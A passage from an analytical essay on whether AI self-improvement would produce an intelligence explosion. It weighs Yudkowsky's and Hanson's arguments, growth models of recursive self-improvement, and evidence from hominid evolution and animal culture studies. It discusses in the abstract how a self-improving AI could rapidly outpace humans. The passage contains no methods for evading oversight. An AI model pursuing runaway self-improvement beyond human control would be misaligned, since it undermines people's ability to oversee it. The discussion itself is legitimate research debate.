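Hanson replied that species boundaries explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Useful genes could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, so an improvement in the human brain could spread only as humans themselves spread. But people pass on ideas by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far the first group to innovate can get ahead. In Hanson's view, farming and industry therefore produced smaller gaps between winners and losers than early life did, when one form apparently eliminated all others. He asked why one AI's innovations would not spread to other AIs.

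Yudkowsky answered that the important innovations would be changes to the AI's own mind, and a person can't install a better cortical algorithm. Even if AI systems traded such improvements freely, humans would be excluded, much as chimpanzees were excluded from human genetic change. Innovations leaking between AI systems could still stop any one of them from getting far ahead, so this doesn't refute Hanson's argument. But it means a takeoff spread across a whole economy could be as disruptive for people as one inside a single laboratory.

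By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little towards Hanson on this point. He still expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be so large that a lead of a few days would be decisive. But open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms, and he now thought a takeoff shared among many systems was at least conceivable.

Their other disagreement was about feedback. The intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in choosing the mutations that led to *Homo sapiens*. Later, people used their inventions to make more inventions, but their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, making its growth much faster than anything in either record.

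### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to restate this argument as a question with a measurable answer. He used the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for the ability that a mind gains by working on itself.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which split further atoms. If the average neutron leads to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction depends on both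 the length of each cycle and the return from it.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, if ability grows only with the natural logarithm of effort, an AI that adds its own ability to an outside effort of 1,000 units starts at 6.908, reaches 6.915 after one round, and gains almost nothing from further rounds. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI makes the world economy grow faster without runaway growth in any single system. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the cycle is short, because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new factories. Yudkowsky defended the intelligence explosion, and much of his case rests on the hominid record.

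### No tenfold slowdown

If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, hominid evolution should have slowed down. Yudkowsky saw no sign of a slowdown. By his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million.

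He anticipated the objection that these are just three names given to fossils, and that the earlier step might have been a much larger improvement. He answered that brain size, tools, campfires and signs of speech all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate. The brain volumes reported by Tattersall and colleagues allow a rough check. From about 350 millilitres in the earliest species to about 890 in *Homo erectus*, brains grew by around 170 millilitres per million years on Yudkowsky's dates. From there to today's 1,330, they grew by around 240 millilitres per million years. In percentage terms, growth was faster in the earlier period, at 34 per cent per million years compared with 25 per cent in the later one. The averages also leave out the long pauses that Gingerich found. Still, neither calculation shows a slowdown anywhere near tenfold.

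Yudkowsky also drew on the total growth in brain size. He put the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's (the averages in Tattersall and colleagues give 3.3). If large gains in intelligence always required exponentially more hardware, he argued, humans should have needed something like a hundredfold increase.

The fourfold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans is compatible with logarithmic returns, under which self-improvement would fizzle out. A fourfold increase is two doublings, and each doubling might add the same large amount of ability. The comparison excludes only models in which the gap in ability should have needed many more than two doublings. In any case, Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference lay in how the brain is organised rather than in its size. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus*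 brain had been enough, humans would have evolved much sooner.

### Why a more efficient brain grew larger

The report's most original argument concerns how much of the body's energy goes to the brain, which is about 20 per cent in humans. Selection should move energy to wherever it most improves survival and reproduction, so in a species at evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should help about as much in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If the animal already thinks about as well as is useful, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky pointed out that hominid brains grew instead, and concluded that better brain organisation had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

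Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total, because each dollar buys much more light.

A simple model shows what the inference requires. In it, a brain has n units, each of which does an amount e of thinking and lowers fitness by c. Total thinking is en, and selection favours the brain size at which the fitness gained from thinking, minus cn, is greatest.

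- If the benefit is 2√(en), the best size is n = e/c². Doubling efficiency doubles the brain.

- If the benefit is ln(en), the best size is n = 1/c. Efficiency makes no difference.

- If the benefit levels off faster than a logarithm, greater efficiency makes the brain shrink.

With the square root, the brain still grows even though each extra unit of thinking is worth less than the one before. So the growth of hominid brains is evidence against steeply falling returns, but it is compatible with diminishing returns. In the model, a fall in the cost c could also explain the growth. Halving c doubles the best size under the logarithm and quadruples it under the square root, even with no improvement in the brain's organisation. If stone tools and better food made energy easier to get, as Key suggests they may have, part of the growth could have come from that.

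The benefit in this argument is reproductive success, which intelligence affects only indirectly. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's frequent example of extreme human ability, had one child. In a summary of his report, Yudkowsky wrote that brain growth should count as evidence of rising returns in fitness, not as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and accepted that the fitness returns may have levelled off recently. That would fit the decline in human brain volume since the Pleistocene.

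### Stronger selection on brains

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection there was for intelligence. Once hominids relied on their intelligence, differences in it would have mattered more for survival, and selection on brains would have strengthened. Yudkowsky considered whether this selection had been a thousand times as strong since *Homo erectus* as before. If so, the last 1.8 million years might account for as much total selection on brains as all earlier brain evolution, and returns could have fallen steeply even though the record looks steady.

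One of his two replies was that complex changes have to happen in sequence. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, then A has to become common before selection can favour B, however strong the selection is. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, so it makes sense that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than a new organ.

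His other reply used two standard results from population genetics. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of size N. The times in years below assume N = 100,000 and a generation of 30 years.

| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years |
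|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 23,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,700 | 230,000 |

A mutation with a tenth of the advantage is ten times less likely to spread, and takes ten times as long when it does. Yudkowsky argued that if the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply as brains became more sophisticated, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped. Since it continued, he inferred that each new mutation must still have given a substantial advantage.

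The value of intelligence is again measured in offspring here. Yudkowsky recognised that a slightly cleverer individual might win far more than a slightly larger share of mates or status, in which case tiny gains in ability could spread quickly. An AI working on a problem in biology would get no such bonus for being slightly better than its rivals. He treated this as a limited exception, but it could be a large one if hominids used their intelligence mainly to outwit one another, as he had supposed in his 2008 sketch.

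He also argued that diminishing returns would have let other species catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world through far better poison, whereas a single species dominates by intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give a reason to doubt this inference, which is that humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and occupy the niche another clever tool-user would need. A species that arrives first and removes its competitors will be alone whether returns to intelligence are increasing or diminishing.

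### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky called the central step of his argument "folding in". It starts with the relationship between the evolutionary effort that went into brains and the intelligence that resulted, then supposes that the intelligence supplies the effort. He gave no formula for hominids, but a simple one makes the logic clear.

Suppose a mind's ability is I = P^a, where P is the cumulative optimisation that has gone into it and the exponent a describes the returns. Doubling the optimisation doubles the ability when a is 1, less than doubles it when a is below 1, and more than doubles it when a is above 1.

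Under natural selection with steady pressure, P grows in proportion to time, so

I = t^a

If the mind's own ability does the optimising, P grows at a rate equal to I:

dP/dt = P^a

Starting from P = 1, the solutions are

P = (1 + (1 − a)t)^(1/(1 − a)) for a below 1

P = e^t for a = 1

P = (1 − (a − 1)t)^(−1/(a − 1)) for a above 1

Growth is polynomial when a is below 1, exponential when a equals 1 and, as in Moravec's equation, hyperbolic when a is above 1, reaching infinity at t = 1/(a − 1). The next table compares ability at t = 9 in the two cases. Both start with P and I equal to 1, and the outside pressure stays at its starting strength.

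| a | Ability under steady outside pressure | Ability under self-improvement | Growth under self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.5 | Polynomial |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 323 | Polynomial |
| 1 | 10 | 8,103 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 100 billion | Hyperbolic, infinite at t = 10 |

Folding in speeds up growth in every row, which supports Yudkowsky's general point, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on a. To tell from the evolutionary record whether a is 0.9 or 1.1, someone would have to distinguish a final ability of 7.9 from one of 12.6. After folding in, the final abilities for those two values of a differ by a factor of about 300 million.

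No fossil provides a measurement that precise. Fossils preserve evidence of brain volume rather than ability, and a different scale for ability would give a different a. They also don't show how strong selection on intelligence was. If selection pressure increased, so that cumulative optimisation grew as t^b, then ability grew as t^(ab), and we could infer only the product ab from the record. Suppose ability grew as the square of time. Then a could be 2 with steady pressure, 1 with b = 2, or ½ with b = 4. If ability then feeds back into optimisation, the result is an infinity in the first case, exponential growth in the second and linear growth in the third.

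Yudkowsky thought that selection pressure on hominid brains had almost certainly risen, so he took the slight acceleration in brain size as compatible with merely linear returns (a = 1), the boundary between polynomial and hyperbolic growth. He used arguments about energy and mutations to support the view that a was not lower, and both arguments concern reproductive success.

The formula also leaves out the unit of time. If dP/dt = cP^a, the constant c determines whether t = 9 means nine days or nine centuries. Its value depends on how quickly an AI can find, build and test improvements to itself. Yudkowsky expected most of these improvements to be changes in software. He acknowledged that slow instruments and experiments might limit the pace, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor, but noted that most human laboratories shut down at night. If equipment were the main constraint, he reasoned,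 researchers would run it around the clock, as they do with telescopes and particle accelerators.

Yudkowsky expected self-improving systems either to stall or to break through, with only a narrow range in between. The power law has no threshold between these outcomes, since any mind with intelligence above zero keeps improving. A threshold requires a further assumption, such as that a mind below a certain level can't improve its own design at all. Yudkowsky made this kind of assumption, and guessed that the threshold lay well above a program that only optimises code and well below a fast AI with von Neumann's ability.

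### Whether engineers face the same difficulties

Folding in takes the returns that natural selection got and applies them to an AI, which would work more like an engineer. Yudkowsky did not think the returns would be equal, because natural selection has no foresight and can keep only designs whose intermediate stages are useful. It has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, such as in a molecule that cells use to make fuel, because an incomplete wheel is seldom useful. A human engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. Yudkowsky concluded that each step towards intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution had a very long head start.

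This doesn't settle how the difficulty changes from one step to the next. Yudkowsky considered a case in which engineers need 80 years to build an AI as able as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Engineers would be far faster than evolution at both steps, but the second would take them longer than the first. He said this would astonish him, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than 2 million more to reach modern humans, and the brains have most of their structures in common. He compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and thought it would be odd if engineers who could make the cake failed at the icing.

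Yudkowsky objected that the 80-and-90-year case requires a particular irregularity for which there is no evidence. But engineers often do the easy work first, and difficulty then rises steadily without any irregularity, as it has in chip making. He also allowed that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks with methods that don't extend to the rest of what humans do, just as the methods of chess programs hadn't extended beyond chess. The evolutionary order of difficulty would then be a poor guide.

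Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution without engineering shortcuts. Simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time could do about 10^16. Much of natural selection acted on traits that AI doesn't need, such as immune systems, so the true requirement could be far lower. They could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. It is therefore extremely uncertain how much more efficient engineers are than natural selection, and the hominid record can't reduce that uncertainty.

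### Whether accumulating knowledge was a one-time gain

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that better brains account for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. But humans also have language and a far larger population, and crediting more of the difference to these factors means crediting less to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky worked through this problem as a series of claims and replies.

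Sceptics claim that no single brain discovered how to use electricity. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across centuries, and a species can acquire that capacity only once. If most of the human advantage came from acquiring it, we should not expect a better brain than ours to bring another gain of the same size.

An obvious reply is that chimpanzees with perfect communication would still not learn algebra in a million years, so individual intelligence must matter as well. Another is that humans may have only just begun to accumulate knowledge efficiently. People cannot copy a skill from one head to another, or make a thousand Einsteins who read one another's minds. AI systems might do both. Yudkowsky's example of human inefficiency was a chess game of 1999 between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far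 better than its best members would have done alone, but Kasparov won. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the example much weaker.)

The sceptic can answer that the first small amount of sharing may be worth more than all the rest. Suppose a group's power is its number of members multiplied by the fraction of each member's work that others can build on, and that a group with no sharing has the power of one member. A thousand people who share 1 per cent of their work then have a power of 10, and defeat 100 million who share nothing and have a power of 1. But even if a thousand people share everything, their power is only 1,000, and they lose to 100 million who share 1 per cent and have a power of a million.

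Yudkowsky replied that if speech had delivered nearly all of the gain, the printing press and the industrial revolution should not have added so much. The reply has some force, though many things besides better communication contributed to industry. AI systems could also copy themselves and become very numerous, which would remove the disadvantage that the thousand perfect sharers have in the example.

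A related sceptical claim is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality. Chimpanzees can't represent the number 37, whereas people can perhaps think about anything thinkable. Greg Egan calls this a General Intelligence Theorem in one of his novels. The idea resembles the computer science result that any sufficiently flexible computer can simulate any other. Yudkowsky found this claim much weaker than the one about communication. Given unlimited time and paper, someone who can't understand linear algebra could carry out every step of a simulation of von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

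His general answer was that every improvement is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, so the question is whether more such gains remain. He could think of several that humans have never had, such as rewriting their own mental code and expanding onto new hardware, and he was "extremely skeptical" that all the large thresholds lie in our past. He also conceded that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some past gain was unrepeatable, so this part of the case rests on a judgement about what future minds could do.

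Other writers have continued to defend the sceptical version. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes the difference in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees as, in an important sense, a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson interprets the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. He says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind. Comparisons of apes with young children can test part of this disagreement, because they separate what an individual can work out from what it has learned from others.

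### The outside view and the Lucas critique

A disagreement about method underlay these arguments. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each step. An estimate based on similar past cases is called the outside view, and one based on the details of the present case is called the inside view. Yudkowsky quotes a 2008 blog post in which Hanson applied the outside view to AI. Hanson used the earlier changes of growth mode as his past cases and warned that people always find reasons why the current case is exceptional. In another post, he advised testing new concepts on familiar matters with plenty of data before relying on them for the distant future.

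Yudkowsky answered with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, higher inflation had gone along with lower unemployment. When the American central bank accepted more inflation in order to lower unemployment, businesses and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern changed. Lucas argued that a pattern may hold only while the conditions that produce it stay the same, so a forecaster who expects those conditions to change needs a model of the causes.

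Like Solomonoff, Yudkowsky took his example from computer hardware. Human engineers had doubled the capacity of chips about every 18 months. If the engineers were minds running a million times as fast as a human brain, a year of thought would take them 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if they still took 18 months to design the next chip. He once put a version of this argument to Ray Kurzweil, whose chart continued the same trend past the point where computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going.

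Yudkowsky also complained that people who take the outside view disagree about what to compare AI with. Kurzweil chose the trend in chips, and Hanson chose farming and industry. A participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. These comparisons give different forecasts, and the outside view provides no way to choose among them. Yudkowsky thought that past cases are a good guide when the new case is as similar to them as they are to one another, such as when predicting this year's shopping from last year's.

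Hanson's position is stronger than this suggests, because causal models of things nobody has observed are easy to invent, and a model with enough unmeasured parts can give almost any answer. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. When he objected that Hanson's model of an economy of copied minds left out smarter minds, Hanson replied that every formal model has to omit some important factors, and that omitting them doesn't mean considering them negligible.

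The Lucas critique also applies to folding in. The exponent *a* summarises how intelligence responded to random mutation in a population of apes. An AI that edits its own software would change the method of search, the material it works on and the measure of success, so we have no reason to expect the exponent to stay the same. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed writing down many possible growth curves, together with their causes, and discarding those that conflict with history. He expected this to settle only a few yes-or-no questions, but he thought one of them was whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and that the answer was yes.

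### Observers and lucky planets

The hominid record may also be misleading because only intelligent beings can study it. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, everyone who asked how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it means that our own existence can't show that evolving intelligence was easy.

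How far this undermines the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as though you were a random member of the class of observers like you. All such observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so its evolution here is no evidence of how easily it evolves. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence counts in favour of theories on which there are more observers like you. Easy evolution then becomes far more probable, possibly by a factor as large as 10^1000. But if you gave any initial probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, the same reasoning makes that certain, which many people would count against the assumption.

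Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that holds up without it. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. The selection effect does not require intelligence to appear on other branches of the evolutionary tree, so these abilities were probably not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. However, no other branch reached human ability, and an octopus brain may work in a way that could never be scaled up to it.

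They also used the timing of events. Hanson had illustrated the method with five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open by trial and error. Almost everyone who tries to open all five within one hour fails. In one of the rare successes, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Their average times differ by up to a hundredfold, but anyone who spent several hours on one of them would have run out of time. Among successful attempts, the hard steps therefore take about equally long on average, however hard each one is.

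On Earth, the deadline is the end of the planet's habitable period, roughly a billion years from now. A hard step is one expected to take longer than the whole period. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to t^n, so with seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets that complete them all would do so as early as Earth did. With hundreds of hard steps, finishing this early would be extremely improbable.

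Hard steps should also be far apart. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given step followed the previous one within 6 million years is about 0.5 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky went further and judged the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* too short to be a plausible hard step. That holds if the step required *Australopithecus*. But if its prerequisites had been in place for hundreds of millions of years, a single very lucky change could have happened within the last 6 million.

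Even if evolution needed great luck to make a change, engineers may still be able to make it, because they can reach designs that natural selection almost never finds. Yudkowsky expected any hard step to lie below the intelligence of a mouse, but he considered how one might appear in AI research. Systems of many different designs would improve themselves for a while and then all get stuck at about the same level. He suggested, without much confidence, that researchers should then worry about the first system to get past that level, since the rest of the way might be easy.

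## Brains or accumulated culture as the cause of human dominance, 2007 to 2026

Humans have larger brains than chimpanzees, and they also inherit knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. Yudkowsky argues from the hominid record that brains explain much of human dominance. If he is right, a better AI design might bring a gain as large as the one that separates people from chimpanzees. If accumulated culture explains most of human dominance, a single clever AI would be more like a genius born 100,000 years ago, who would have lived and died as a forager. The AI could still gain a great deal if it could draw on human culture or build on the work of its own copies.

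### Neurons in a large primate brain

Counts of neurons give little support to the idea that humans have a special kind of brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons and counting a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. That is close to what they expected for any primate with a brain that size, because the number of neurons in primates rises roughly in proportion to brain mass. In rodents, larger brains have larger and sparser neurons, and she estimated that a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to hold 86 billion.

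The cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of reasoning and planning, has about 16 billion neurons in humans and an estimated 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. In 2014 another group counted about 37 billion cortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number.

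Pilot whales' lack of technology shows that having many neurons is not enough to produce it. It doesn't show that neurons are unimportant, because pilot whales also have no hands and can't light fires. The neuron counts also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain is organised, but they don't refute it, because they don't measure how the cells are connected.

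### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

A larger brain might make an animal better at every kind of thinking, or humans may have evolved particular skills for learning from other people, which children then use to learn everything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) called the second idea the cultural intelligence hypothesis in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If it is correct, at some age children should understand objects no better than apes do but already be far better at dealing with others. If larger brains improve all abilities, children should be ahead in both.

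The team gave 16 tasks to apes and to children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
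| Average age in years | 2.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The totals fit the cultural hypothesis. On the physical tasks, the chimpanzees were better at using the stick and adding quantities, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted. The social comparison may have favoured the children, because a human ran every test and the apes had to interpret another species. However, the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

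Two studies of other animals give more reason to doubt the physical comparison. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than those of apes, and got results largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match in a bird with a brain of about 15 grams. Either brain size makes hardly any difference to understanding objects, or the tests are too coarse to detect the difference. The second seems more likely, since a human adult would find these tasks trivial. Equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees therefore don't show that larger brains added little to general ability.

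The children's lead in social skills is better evidence, but it may not come entirely from specialised brain circuits. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that slow physical development helps turn human infants into social learners. A young chimpanzee can soon explore alone, whereas a human baby is alert for months before it can move around, so it spends that time watching its caregivers.

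### A puzzle box in three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children could build on a first solution to a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. The chimpanzees and monkeys could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

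| Participants | Time with the box | Number who solved the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours per group | 1 |
| One group of about 20 capuchins | 53 hours | 0 |
| 35 children aged 3 to 4, in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 15 |
| 35 children aged 3 to 4, each alone | 20 minutes at most | 9 |

The researchers trained a female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages, but these groups did little better. The children worked on the box together. They taught one another in words 23 times, copied what they had just seen and gave away 215 of their rewards. The chimpanzees and capuchins gave away none. All 15 children who solved the final stage had copied others or received help or gifts, and none of the 11 children without such support solved it. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative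 culture possible.

The last row of the table comes from *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020), in which 35 children were given the same box on their own. Nine solved it, compared with 15 of the 35 children in groups, a difference that could be chance. The difference was clearer for the first stage, which 27 of the children in groups solved, compared with 16 of those working alone.

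How much this matters depends on what counts as cumulative culture. Some researchers use the term for any practice that improves as people pass it on and modify it. Others require that no individual could have invented the result alone. Reindl and colleagues point out that the puzzle box meets only the first definition, because some children can solve it unaided.

Their result also suggests that individual ability matters. About a quarter of the children did alone, within 20 minutes, what one chimpanzee in 33 did during 30 hours in a group. But the children had grown up among buttons, dials and toys, so culture had already prepared them for the box. The experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from better brains and how much from three or four years of living with machines.

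National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* reports other doubts from the primatologist Victoria Horner. She wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. She also thought cumulative culture might exist in chimpanzees but be extremely rare, because they take longer to invent new behaviours and need more demonstrations to pass them on.

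### Skills that animals can copy but not invent

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others a skill they fail to discover alone. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box with a blue tab that blocked a red one. A bee had to push the blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push the red tab and reach sugar water. Untrained colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained some bees, which took about two days and required a temporary reward for the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a trained one, five learned to open the box.

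van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None succeeded in three months, although balls lay all around and the animals tried repeatedly. After the researchers trained one female in each of the two groups, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had watched it at least nine times, and the order in which they learned fitted who had watched whom.

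These results make it hard to claim that only humans can learn from others what they can't invent, although three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could ever have found the solution. In both experiments, humans designed the solution and trained the first animals to perform it, so neither shows animals producing such a skill in the first place. Nobody tested whether the learners would add a further step of their own.

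*Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that some of the techniques wild chimpanzees use to crack nuts, extract honey and catch termites developed cumulatively. Boesch inferred this from differences between communities, because nobody had watched the techniques develop.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture is different because it can keep moving into new kinds of behaviour, which they call being open-ended, whereas animal traditions improve within narrow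 limits. Morgan has suggested that animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals.

If that suggestion is correct, the distinctive feature of human culture depends on something individual human minds can do. A group of AI systems could then copy one another perfectly and still stop improving, if none of them could think of anything new enough to be worth copying.

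### Stone tools beyond one maker's invention

Archaeologists can look for when tools became too complicated for one person to invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the distinct steps needed to make stone tools of different ages. They estimated what was possible without cumulative culture from the tools of living primates, stone worked by people with no experience, and stone flaked at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges of step counts.

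| Period | Steps per tool | Comparison with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million–600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Far above at the upper end |

The baseline may be too high for early hominids, because the inexperienced people in the experiments had modern brains and had seen modern tools. A lower baseline would put the start of cumulative culture earlier. Stone also survives far better than wood or hide, so evidence of early accumulation in other materials could have been lost. Key dates regular bone toolmaking to 1.5 million years ago, and spears, digging sticks and wooden structures to at least 400,000 years ago.

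Complexity can also be measured by how the parts of a technique depend on one another, as in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*. Striking a flake in the Oldowan manner involves four nested levels of action. Toolmakers of the late Acheulean, the hand-axe tradition, first prepared the surface they were going to strike, which raised the number to six. This increase looks smaller than the rise from 6 steps to 18.

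In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) asked how people must have passed on 103 Palaeolithic practices for those practices to survive. They infer that hominids could explain things to one another openly, perhaps by combining gestures with speech, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. Colagè and d'Errico relied on present-day archaeologists to judge how hard each practice was to learn, and acknowledge that this could bias their results.

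We can't tell from the date of 600,000 years ago whether brains or culture came first. In Gingerich's data, brains began their second period of growth about 700,000 years ago, after a long pause, but both dates are too uncertain for the 100,000-year gap to settle the order. Larger brains could have let hominids learn more complicated techniques, or the spread of such techniques could have favoured larger brains.

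Key describes the same difficulty with hands. People today with longer fingers and stronger grips use stone flakes more efficiently, so toolmaking could have favoured such hands. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the middle finger's joint against heavy loads, but hand-axes appear about 350,000 years earlier. Either the projection evolved because hominids were using heavy tools, or it had already evolved and made those tools practical. Key regards this as a "chicken and egg" problem because so few fossil hands have been found.

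Social organisation is another possible cause of human dominance. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that teaching, accurate copying and the recombination of ideas evolved as adaptations to a hunter-gatherer way of life. Foragers live with many unrelated people, divide their labour and move often between camps, so ideas can spread between groups by many routes. In a small, closed band, even an innovator with an excellent brain could have had nobody new to learn from.

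### Henrich's model of lost skills

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled how population size affects culture, using Tasmania as the example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia over 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Earlier inhabitants had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both practices disappeared during the isolation.

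In the model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α. Results vary by an amount β, so a lucky or inventive learner sometimes does better than the expert. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

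The first term is what copying loses. The second is what the population gains because the next generation can copy the best of N attempts. Skill rises only if the population exceeds

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The next table applies the formulas to skills of increasing difficulty, in a population the size of Tasmania's.

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Population needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 people, in units of β |
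|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 33,600 | −2.1 |

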